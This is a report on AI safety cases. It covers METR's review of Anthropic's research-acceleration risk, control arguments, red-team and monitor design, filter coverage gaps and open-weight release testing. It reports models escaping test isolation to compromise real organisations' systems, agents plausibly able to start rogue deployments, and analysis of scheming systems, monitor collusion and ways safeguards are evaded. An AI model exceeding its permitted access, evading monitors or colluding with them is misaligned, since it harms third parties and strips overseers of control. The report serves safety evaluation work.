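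Test scores alone could no longer support that claim, because the model had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests, scoring so highly that they could not separate a very capable system from a dangerously capable one. SmarterX, an AI education company, noted that the model reached a 427-fold speed-up on a kernel optimisation test, where the threshold of 300 represented 40 hours of human work.

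Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements in scaffolding and tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why the answers were weak evidence about the risk. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 40% and someone who thought it was 0.01% would both have chosen it, so even if all 16 had answered "unlikely", the survey would have ruled out only probabilities of 50% or more.

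Five of the 16 respondents initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them, and four then agreed the chance was below 50%. The company said they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The fifth never answered the question directly, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a negative. METR also warned that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result, although it had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them. The survey's wording may also have biased the result, because it asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

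Even a better-worded survey would have depended on people's ability to judge the model. METR's experience running randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity made it doubt that people estimate such effects accurately. Anthropic staff estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, according to Anthropic figures quoted in the AI newsletter *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026).

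METR was especially sceptical that staff could judge the upper limits of elicitation for a model they had not used for long. This doubt weakens the premise about gains after release. Anthropic had tried to allow for such gains by asking staff about the next three months and better tools, but it had only their guesses of the gains' size.

The argument also left out a route to the harm. Anthropic claimed that the model could not fully automate research, but METR replied that progress could speed up dramatically without full automation. AI systems might write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the overall direction. METR also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would give early warning of dangerous automation in other fields. Unless that assumption holds, a model that cannot automate AI research might still be able to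 automate work in biology or cybersecurity.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR's own evaluations supported that conclusion, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report's evidence alone.

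### A threshold inside the range of error

Within months, the main question had become acceleration without full automation. According to a news report republished by Webull, Anthropic rated the risk as low in August 2026, but with less confidence because its most concrete tests were saturating. The company said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it to define "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's policy sets two conditions. Its models' overall capabilities must be improving, or the company must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI doing research, not from more computing power or other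 inputs.

A private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of acceleration just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used data from the same document to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

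METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with the August report that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

On the same day, the organisation released a broader study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa sets out the uncertainty:

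| Basis for the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of a combined benchmark score | 1.9 times |
| Confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Alternative assumptions about how difficult the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Overall rates that would not have surprised METR | from about 1.3 to 3 times |

METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026. A threshold of two lies well inside all of these ranges, so Anthropic could no longer show a margin of safety on this measure. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study and wrote in a personal capacity, concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

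METR's judgement that the risk was low is consistent with its doubts about the threshold, because a system can cross an early-warning threshold without causing a catastrophe. But a developer in this position can no longer base its case on the system being clearly too weak to accelerate research.

### What can replace a saturated test?

A developer whose tests have saturated can still point to other evidence. Harder tests may restore a margin, forecasts may estimate how far a system is likely to advance, and records of its use may show what it does in practice. These methods can replace some of the evidence the tests provided, though automated research is an unusually difficult threat to assess with any of them.

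METR introduced harder tests in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Some of the new tasks were much longer and more open-ended (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

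Since research requires judgement, a developer could base a new margin on such failures. That margin would support the claim that a system cannot fully automate research, but it would do much less to rule out the partial automation that METR had warned about, because people can supply the judgement while AI does the rest. Experts also have to score much of this work by hand, so evaluators cannot easily collect the hundreds of attempts that a tight statistical bound requires.

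Forecasts can help support the premise that a system will remain unable to cause harm. In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR extrapolated capability trends to judge the risk from further development over the next six months. Its judgement was conditional on those trends continuing.

We can then express a margin as a length of time. Newsroom America reports that the length of tasks leading models could complete had been doubling every four months. If a harm required tasks eight times as long as a system could manage, three doublings would close the gap in a year. If the doubling time fell to two months, the gap would close in six months. Automated research could cause this kind of acceleration, so a forecast that assumes a steady trend is least reliable for the threat it is supposed to address. METR's findings about Anthropic suggest that a developer's pace can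 roughly double within a year or so, though they do not refute METR's forecast for an OpenAI model.

Observed use is less artificial than testing, and METR drew much of its confidence about Opus 4.6 from it. Internal records can be more detailed than public experience. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from carrying out a task someone else has specified, to designing an approach to a goal, to deciding which problems are worth working on. The company uses its own data to see how far Claude has progressed. Such a scale can show gradual movement towards a dangerous ability when ordinary tests no longer do. METR also recommended tracking algorithmic efficiency and research spending over time.

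However, public use provides no evidence before a model's release, and it can miss progress that stays inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once the data included newer internal models. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace.

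Staff experience at Anthropic is also hard to interpret. In informal polls in October 2026, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and it seems at first to conflict with an overall acceleration of about a factor of two.

Cotra shows that both figures could be right. Progress depends on computing power as well as on researchers, so doubling the pace of progress through better algorithms alone would require algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to that improvement, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, which is four to nine times. Maintaining the pace takes still more labour as the easier discoveries run out, and Cotra roughly estimates that labour must therefore speed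 up ten times. A developer therefore needs a model of how research works before it can compare staff reports with a threshold for overall progress.

Outsiders also face difficulty because the best evidence about internal use may be commercially sensitive. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and interviewed staff, but did not try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

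## What must be true for safeguards to contain a capable, untrusted system?

A developer who can no longer show that a system is too weak to do harm can argue instead that safeguards would prevent the harm. These include isolation, which limits what the system can reach, monitoring by people or other AI models, and filters that block certain requests and answers. Clymer and colleagues and Balesni and colleagues both set out what such a control argument needs. Taken together, their main premises are:

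1. Nobody can steal the system's weights or tamper with them.
2. The safeguards operate everywhere the system runs.
3. The people and AI models that the safeguards rely on are themselves trustworthy.
4. The red team is at least as good as the system and its users at finding ways to cause harm despite the safeguards.
5. The safeguards work as well in use as they did in tests.

Developers do not always state these premises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' safety policies, called for more detail on the conditions that must hold for automated monitoring and control tests to be valid. It suggested conditions such as faithful written reasoning from the model, a red team with enough expertise, and a monitor that does not collude with the model it watches.

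### Assuming the worst about the system

A control argument must hold even if the untrusted system behaves well for months while waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave. It does not require knowing the system's actual goals.

Control tests avoid a serious weakness of tests that wait for a system to misbehave. Balesni and colleagues describe a scheming system that acts on only one in 10,000 good opportunities. Evaluators who gave it 1,000 convincing opportunities would have less than a 10% chance of seeing it misbehave even once, yet it would misbehave about 100 times if it met a million opportunities in use. In a control test, the red team carries out the attack itself, or instructs a model to do so, and measures how often the safeguards stop it.

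The assumption is conservative about the system's intentions but not its abilities. It may overstate the danger from a harmless system, which is the safer error in a safety case. But if the system is better at attacking than the red team, the test will understate the worst case in use.

Balesni and colleagues class control arguments as a form of inability argument because the developer still has to show that the system cannot get past the safeguards. Developers need much the same evidence for both, and only the task being tested differs. For an inability argument, evaluators might test whether a system can carry out a cyberattack at all, while for a control argument they test whether it can do so from inside its restrictions without being stopped.

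Developers can show a margin of safety here too. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues gave the example of GPT-4, which seemed far from able to copy its own weights off OpenAI's servers.

By 2026 that margin had narrowed. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that during internal cybersecurity tests its models got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or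 kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

Whether a control argument would have worked for those agents depends on which outcome the developer was trying to rule out. METR's findings support the claim that the companies could have shut down a rogue deployment, but they don't rule out one starting. The findings also applied only for a short time, because METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

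### Weights and coverage

How secure the weights need to be depends on who might try to steal them. Balesni and colleagues expect more capable systems to attract more capable thieves, including nation-states, and they count both employees and AI systems as possible insider threats. Securing the weights may not be enough, because a rival who learned the key ideas behind a system could build another without the safeguards. A developer therefore has to reassess this premise as the system becomes more valuable, even if its security has not changed.

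The safeguards also have to cover every route by which people use the system. Suppose that a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests and runs on 99% of the traffic. If dangerous requests are spread evenly across the traffic, the share that gets through is

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 2%

If a filter covers 99% of traffic, an attacker who knows about the uncovered 1% will send every request that way, and all of them will get through. A developer who assumes the worst about users has to plan for that attacker. Making the filter more accurate would not help until it covered the remaining traffic.

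Anthropic had a gap of this kind for eleven months. In May 2025 the company first deployed models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026, those filters did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the company's August 2026 risk report. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic wrote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

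The company had no record of which exchanges the filters would have flagged, so it had to search for misuse afterwards. It had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything that people had written on the platforms during the period. The results were as follows:

| Source of the conversations flagged as high risk | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Deliberate red-team exercises | 378 |
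| Everyone else | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read all 62 unexplained conversations and 30 of those from red-team exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few covered material with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

This is reassuring about the past, but how reassuring depends on how well Sonnet 5 could detect misuse. If it would have flagged 90% of conversations in which someone received dangerous help, a single such conversation would still have had a 10% chance of going unnoticed.

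For the safety case, it matters more that a premise was false for eleven months without Anthropic realising. Testing the filters' accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because they could have worked perfectly wherever they ran. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, published while the gap was open, did not consider the contractor platforms. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. It also said the discovery made it more likely that there were other gaps it did not know about.

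A second incident on the same platforms shows that a developer can stop a problem quickly but be slow to notice it. A few contractors gained access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Mythos Preview was available to them without the biological filters for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but by then the access had been open for several weeks.

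Anthropic's isolation of its models during cybersecurity tests also failed in four incidents. A misconfigured test environment left Claude models connected to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Isolation from the internet is especially important in cybersecurity tests because developers usually run them without the filters that protect the public product, so that they can see everything the model can do.

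Anthropic took months to find all four incidents. It disclosed three of them in July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, after searching about 141,000 test runs. That search missed some runs that also had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work. According to its September assessment, this wider search found no other cases as serious.

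The three incidents disclosed in July involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those the company searched. If such runs occur independently at that rate, a random check of 1,000 runs would have only about a 4% chance of finding one. Some of the six were not independent, since four were attempts at the same exercise against the same target. Even so, a developer who reviews only a small sample of its tests could easily conclude that its isolation works.

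Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That seems right, but some tasks require internet access, so developers need another safeguard to contain the system during those tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident during tests by AISI, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after evaluators had deliberately connected it.

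Anthropic's attempts to explain the incidents also show the advantage of an argument that does not depend on motives. In July the company said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September it thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards this conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. A control argument would have failed under either explanation, because the connection was open and the models could use it.

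### The people and models that safeguards rely on

When one AI model monitors another, the developer has to assume that the monitor is reliable. Clymer and colleagues point out that this assumption needs its own trustworthiness argument. The developer can therefore make the safety case without establishing the monitored system's goals, but still has to establish the monitor's.

The question may be easier to answer for the monitor. A developer could choose an older, weaker model that is less able to scheme, much as Balesni and colleagues suggest using less capable but trusted AI systems to help a red team. But a weaker monitor may not understand what a stronger system is doing. Clymer and colleagues expect monitoring to become difficult once systems do work that people cannot easily evaluate.

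Monitors often read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) call the ability to monitor models a "core pillar" of OpenAI's safety cases. They studied two indirect measures of this ability: how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well models can control what they write. On both measures, models appeared to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up, which fits AISI's December 2026 findings.

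Since any one check can fail, developers try to ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues compare this to giving each wheel of a car its own brakes. A brake cable might snap too rarely to show up in testing, but some cable will snap once enough cars are on the road. The driver can still stop unless all the brakes fail together. The amount of protection therefore depends on whether the failures are independent.

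Suppose that a system can cause some harm only by carrying out five separate acts, that the harm is prevented if anyone notices even one of them, and that the monitors miss each act 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five go unnoticed is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or 0.032%

If the misses are fully correlated, monitors that miss the first act will also miss the other four. The chance that the system goes undetected is then 20%, 625 times higher than if the misses were independent. It is also 20% if the system can do the harm in a single act, because the monitors then have only one act to detect.

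Real cases will often fall somewhere in between. Suppose that in a fraction c of attacks the misses are fully correlated, and that in the rest they are independent. The chance that the whole attack goes unnoticed is then

c × 0.2 + (1 − c) × 0.00032

| Situation | Chance that the harm goes unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Five acts, independent misses | 0.032% |
| Five acts, fully correlated misses in 1% of attacks | 0.23% |
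| Five acts, fully correlated misses in 10% of attacks | 2.0% |
| Five acts, fully correlated misses in every attack | 20% |
| One act | 20% |

To keep the chance below 0.1%, the developer would have to show that c is below about 0.34%. A small amount of correlation can therefore matter more than the accuracy of the monitors. If the monitors improved to miss only 10% of acts but c stayed at 10%, the chance would still be about 1%.

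Monitors may make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data. One strategy might get past all of them, or a user might find a single input that makes the system misbehave and disables its monitors. Clymer and colleagues also consider the possibility that the system and its monitors coordinate. An untrusted system has good reason to look for a kind of act that all the monitors miss, because it could then build its whole attack from acts of that kind. A developer who assumes that the system pursues its best strategy therefore cannot assume that its monitors fail independently.

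Developers can reduce some of this correlation by training monitors on different data, then test whether the monitors still make the same mistakes. In the example, if the misses are independent, monitors that missed the first act should miss the second 20% of the time. If they miss it 60% of the time, the 0.032% figure is far too low.

Measuring the complete attack directly would take many more tests. By the 3/n rule, a red team would need about 9,400 failed attacks in a row to show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 0.032%. A developer who wants to claim a rate that low will probably have to infer it from the rate for single acts, and will therefore need evidence about correlation.

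The number of attempts matters too. A system that gets caught may not get another chance, since the developer can withdraw or further restrict it. But Balesni and colleagues note that under some arrangements failed attempts could go unnoticed for a long time. If the safeguards blocked attacks without anyone realising they were deliberate, the system could keep trying. With a success rate of 0.032% per attack, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attacks is about 3%.

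### Whether the red team is good enough

Any measured miss rate depends on who carried out the attacks. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes an AISI study in which the same monitor missed as few as 0.2% of successful harmful actions in standard tests but 23% after researchers prepared the attacks better. A developer who ran only the standard tests could have underestimated the risk by a factor of more than 100.

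Clymer et al. and Balesni et al. nevertheless give reasons why a red team might be better than the system at finding attacks, even if the system is very capable. The red team can try an attack, see why it failed and try again, whereas the system usually risks being caught the first time. The red team may also know how the safeguards work when the system does not. It can use tools the system lacks and get help from trusted AI models.

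Repeated attempts alone can make up for a large difference in skill. Suppose that the safeguards have a flaw which the system would have a 15% chance of exploiting on its only attempt. A weaker red team has just a 5% chance per attempt, but makes 50 independent attempts. Its chance of finding the flaw is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

If the developer fixes the flaw whenever the red team finds it, the chance that the system exploits it falls from 15% to about 1.2%. But if the attack depends on an idea that nobody on the red team would ever have, all 50 attempts will miss the flaw and the chance stays at 15%.

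Clymer and colleagues think developers of moderately capable systems might be able to show that a red team is good enough at finding ways around the safeguards. However, a system whose work is beyond human ability might also find ways that no red team has considered. They add that this does not necessarily follow, because a system cannot devote all its computing power to planning an escape while also doing its assigned work, but they are unsure how much this limit would help. Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show that a red team is more capable than the system, and consider it unclear whether this could be true at all for sufficiently capable systems.

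The red team's other advantages may also shrink. A system could learn about its safeguards during deployment, especially if its copies can share what they learn. Balesni and colleagues recommend keeping the safeguards' details secret from the system and limiting what its copies share. Secrecy is probably hardest to maintain when the system works inside the company that built it, because it may help write the software the safeguards run on.

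Some evidence suggested that people still had the advantage over models from early 2026. METR found that AI agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to verify, but that they were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. A METR staff member also spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses, though none severely undermined the major claims in the company's sabotage risk report (METR, 2026).

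A skilled red team also has to want to find flaws. Finding one can delay a release, which gives a developer's own staff a reason not to look hard. Balesni and colleagues suggest tying part of the red team's pay to the seriousness of the flaws it finds, giving its members no stock in the company, and including outsiders such as government institutes.

The blue team, which designs the safeguards, is instead tempted to defend only against attacks it expects the red team to try. To counter this, Balesni and colleagues suggest tying part of the blue team's pay to the number of serious incidents over several years of use. They also suggest limiting what the blue team learns about successful attacks, so that it has to build more general defences. They consider the design of good incentives for both teams an open problem.

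Balesni and colleagues propose a procedure in which a judge settles disputes between a red team and a blue team. The red team names something the system might do despite the safeguards, and proposes an attack and a way to test it. The blue team can object that the test is unfair. The judge decides whether the test is good and whether a successful attack would be serious enough to invalidate the safety case. If the attack succeeds, the blue team has to improve the safeguards before the process continues. The process ends when the red team has no more proposals that the judge accepts.

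Balesni and colleagues say that nobody has tested this procedure extensively in practice. Its stopping rule also assumes that the red team won't run out of ideas before the system would, which is the hardest premise to prove. If that assumption is false, the red team may run out of proposals even though the safeguards are unsound.

OpenAI's guidelines for training runs include a similar adversarial check. A staff member looks for flaws in the safety case and assesses the risk independently in a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report. This gives critics a formal role, but the dissenter and the leaders all work for the company that wants to train the model. The guidelines also give auditors and an internal oversight body access to the case.

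### From tests to months of use

Even if the red team is good enough, it tests the safeguards as they are at one time. Balesni and colleagues expect them to become less effective as human reviewers lose concentration during long periods without incidents, as the system's surroundings change and as researchers discover new attacks. In the five-act example, suppose that tired reviewers come to miss 40% of acts instead of 20%. With independent misses, the chance that all five go unnoticed rises from 0.032% to

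0.4⁵ ≈ 1.02%

The miss rate has doubled, but the chance of harm has risen 32-fold. If harm requires several acts to go unnoticed, the risk is very low while the monitors work well, but it rises steeply as their performance declines.

Balesni and colleagues recommend regular simulated attacks, which keep reviewers alert and show whether their performance is declining. Without them, a developer whose monitor raises no alarms for six months can't tell from the records whether the system behaved well or the monitor missed everything. If the developer inserts 200 simulated attacks over that period and the monitor catches 160, the developer has evidence that the miss rate is about 20%, at least for attacks of that kind.

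The simulated attacks must also reflect the conditions of real use. Anthropic said that before the incidents, it had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within the permitted scope. It has since added such tests but expects other gaps remain.

Under Balesni and colleagues' procedure, the red team can keep proposing attacks after release, and the judge decides whether each one warrants pausing or restricting the system immediately or only after further tests. OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause all affected training runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case. A pause helps only if someone finds the problem before the system exploits it.

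Clymer and colleagues recommend releasing a system in stages, so that the conditions of use never differ sharply from those already tested. A developer might, for example, gradually increase how long a system runs without a restart. If individual models began to misbehave more often, the developer could notice while failures were still too rare to happen at the same time. Correlated failures might give no such warning, because AI systems could behave well at every stage and then all act together.

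## Which argument gives more assurance, and what does each cost in usefulness?

Inability and control arguments rely on many of the same tests, but different findings would refute them. Only an inability argument can still hold if the developer loses control of the model's weights.

| | Inability argument | Control argument |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer claims | The system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting | The system could not cause the harm while the safeguards are in place |
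| Main evidence | The system fails proxy tasks after strong elicitation, by a wide margin | A red team fails to cause the harm despite the safeguards |
| Premises they share | The tests are relevant, elicitation brings out full ability, the red team is good enough, and the results hold throughout the deployment window | The same |
| Premises peculiar to each | The system is too weak even with no restrictions, and outsiders' tools and training will not change that | The weights are secure, the safeguards run everywhere and keep working, and the people and models behind them are trustworthy |
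| What would refute it | A demonstration that the system can do the harm in some realistic setting | A successful attack on the safeguards, or a route they do not cover |
| Does it survive theft or release of the weights? | Yes, if outsiders' modifications do not use up the margin | No |

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues rated both arguments on practicality (how soon a developer could make the argument), maximum strength (how much confidence it could give at its best), and scalability (how capable a system can become before the argument stops working).

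| | Inability | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Practicality | Strong, or moderate to strong | Moderate to strong |
| Maximum strength | Strong | Strong |
| Scalability | Weak | Moderate to strong |

The researchers gave inability arguments two practicality ratings, "strong" in a summary graphic and "moderate to strong" in the text. Developers can run capability tests without new research, but understanding the assumptions behind those tests may take considerable work. All the ratings are the researchers' own judgements.

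A "strong" rating for maximum strength means that an argument of that type could bring the risk of catastrophe below an acceptable level without help from any other argument, though a typical one may not. In the earlier example, 95% confidence in each of six independent premises gave about 74% confidence in an inability argument. A control argument adds more premises, and with nine in total at 95% each, confidence drops to about 63%.

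For a very weak system, an inability argument gives more assurance because it has fewer premises and the developer can be nearly certain of each one. But if a system passes the proxy tasks, one of those premises is false and the inability argument gives no assurance, while the control argument may still give 63% assurance.

### Testing the 2024 forecast

To be rated "moderate" for scalability, an argument must work for systems that can automate at least half of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, in at least one of the ten largest economies. A "strong" rating requires it to work for systems whose combined output people can't reliably evaluate. Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments "weak" because a system able to do half of cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities, such as earning enough money online to keep copies of itself running.

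In 2024 they considered existing systems "utterly incapable" of causing a catastrophe in any plausible setting. By 2025, developers could no longer say this confidently about biological weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites two examples. Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a label it uses for models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Neither decision proves that a model could do the harm, but an inability argument fails once the developer cannot rule that out.

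By late 2026, much of the assurance came from safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's flagship model as highly capable across its biology benchmarks, though not distinctly more so than earlier models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, also tested the safeguards, and in one sensitive test every version with the full set refused all the requests. When OpenAI turned off the separate filters, an early version of the model rarely refused, unlike earlier models tested in the same way. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. A new model can lose a protection that its predecessor had, so a developer has to retest the safeguards even if the model's dangerous abilities have barely changed.

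Inability arguments had also weakened for other threats. Anthropic could no longer show a margin of safety on accelerating AI research, and OpenAI's models had got past controls meant to isolate them. The "weak" rating therefore looks right. But developers should not wait until systems can do 50% of all cognitive work before abandoning inability arguments, because a system can acquire one dangerous ability long before then.

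The evidence on control is more mixed. Clymer and colleagues gave 16 examples of safety arguments and ranked monitoring and reading a model's written reasoning among the best overall, though written reasoning has since become less dependable. METR found that AI companies could still have shut down a large rogue deployment, which suggests that control remained feasible in early 2026, at least for that outcome. This finding provides little evidence about systems whose work people cannot evaluate, where Clymer and colleagues thought control might stop scaling.

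### The price of each argument

An inability argument places no restrictions on how people use the system. The developer can release it widely, connect it to other software and let customers retrain it, provided the margin allows for these changes, but the system has to be weak in the relevant respects. A control argument allows people to use a stronger system, but the safeguards make it less useful and need continuous upkeep.

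Suppose a system weak enough for an inability argument can do 20% of a company's tasks, while a stronger one can do 60%. If safeguards prevent a tenth of the stronger system's work, it can still do 54%. A company that insisted on an inability argument would then give up AI help with a further 34% of its tasks. The weaker system is more useful only if safeguards prevent more than two-thirds of the stronger system's work. Strict isolation might prevent that much, since many jobs require internet access or the ability to change important files.

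Filters reduce usefulness in a different way, by blocking requests from harmless users. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous and a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, it will block about 500 harmless requests for every dangerous one it receives. The average customer is rarely affected and may find this acceptable, but vaccine researchers will be blocked far more often because their ordinary questions resemble the dangerous ones.

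Control also gives the developer a chance to respond to what users do. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. This shows that a developer can detect and stop some worrying use, but not how much it misses, which is the figure a control argument needs. A developer can also block users only while it runs the system itself.

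### Open-weight models

A developer can't use a control argument for a model after publishing its weights, because anyone can then run the model without monitoring, train it to stop refusing requests, or remove the filters around it. A safety case for an open-weight model therefore has to rely mainly on inability, and the tests must cover what the model could do after outsiders modify it.

OpenAI tried to measure this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They assumed this attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do substantial further training. They first trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, until its refusal rate was close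 to zero, which did not reduce its abilities. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

The researchers mainly compared their results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" threshold in both fields. They also compared the biology results with those of three leading open-weight models from Chinese developers.

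| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one internal test and worse on the others; similar on outside tests | Worse on every test |
| Compared with other open-weight models | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin | No comparison |
| Performance on hard tasks | Below human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures | No success in simulated network attacks without hints |

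OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in either field. Testing the retrained model supports an inability argument much better than testing the released model, whose refusals would have made it look safer than it was. The researchers also used OpenAI's own training methods, which few attackers could match.

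The margin was still narrow in biology, where the retrained model performed about as well as o3 on average in the outside tests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools fairly simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. In cybersecurity, both models failed every simulated network attack without hints, so those scores could not show which was closer to succeeding. Repeated attempts could also help an attacker. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level exercises. They thought this might be feasible offline for someone with ample resources, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system.

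OpenAI also considered marginal risk, the danger that the release would add to what other open models already made possible, and judged it to be small. The researchers had not given those other models the same additional training, so the comparison probably understated what attackers could already do with them.

But a series of small additions can take open models past any fixed limit. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80, the best open model scores 60, and each new release adds 4 points. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet the fifth release reaches 80. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this kind of problem and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach "High" capability.

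O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that open models tended to trail closed ones by only six to twelve months. If that gap persisted, open models would have approached ChatGPT Agent's biology abilities in the first half of 2026. A developer that wants to keep releasing weights after that needs a way to make a generally capable model weak in particular fields.

### Making a model incapable

The usual approach is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists filtering as a "capability limitation" method, along with unlearning, which aims to erase knowledge after training. Clymer and colleagues instead class unlearning as a control measure. In this report's terms, both methods can support an inability argument, but only if the model stays incapable when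 outsiders try to restore the missing capability.

Lightly filtering training data may achieve little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

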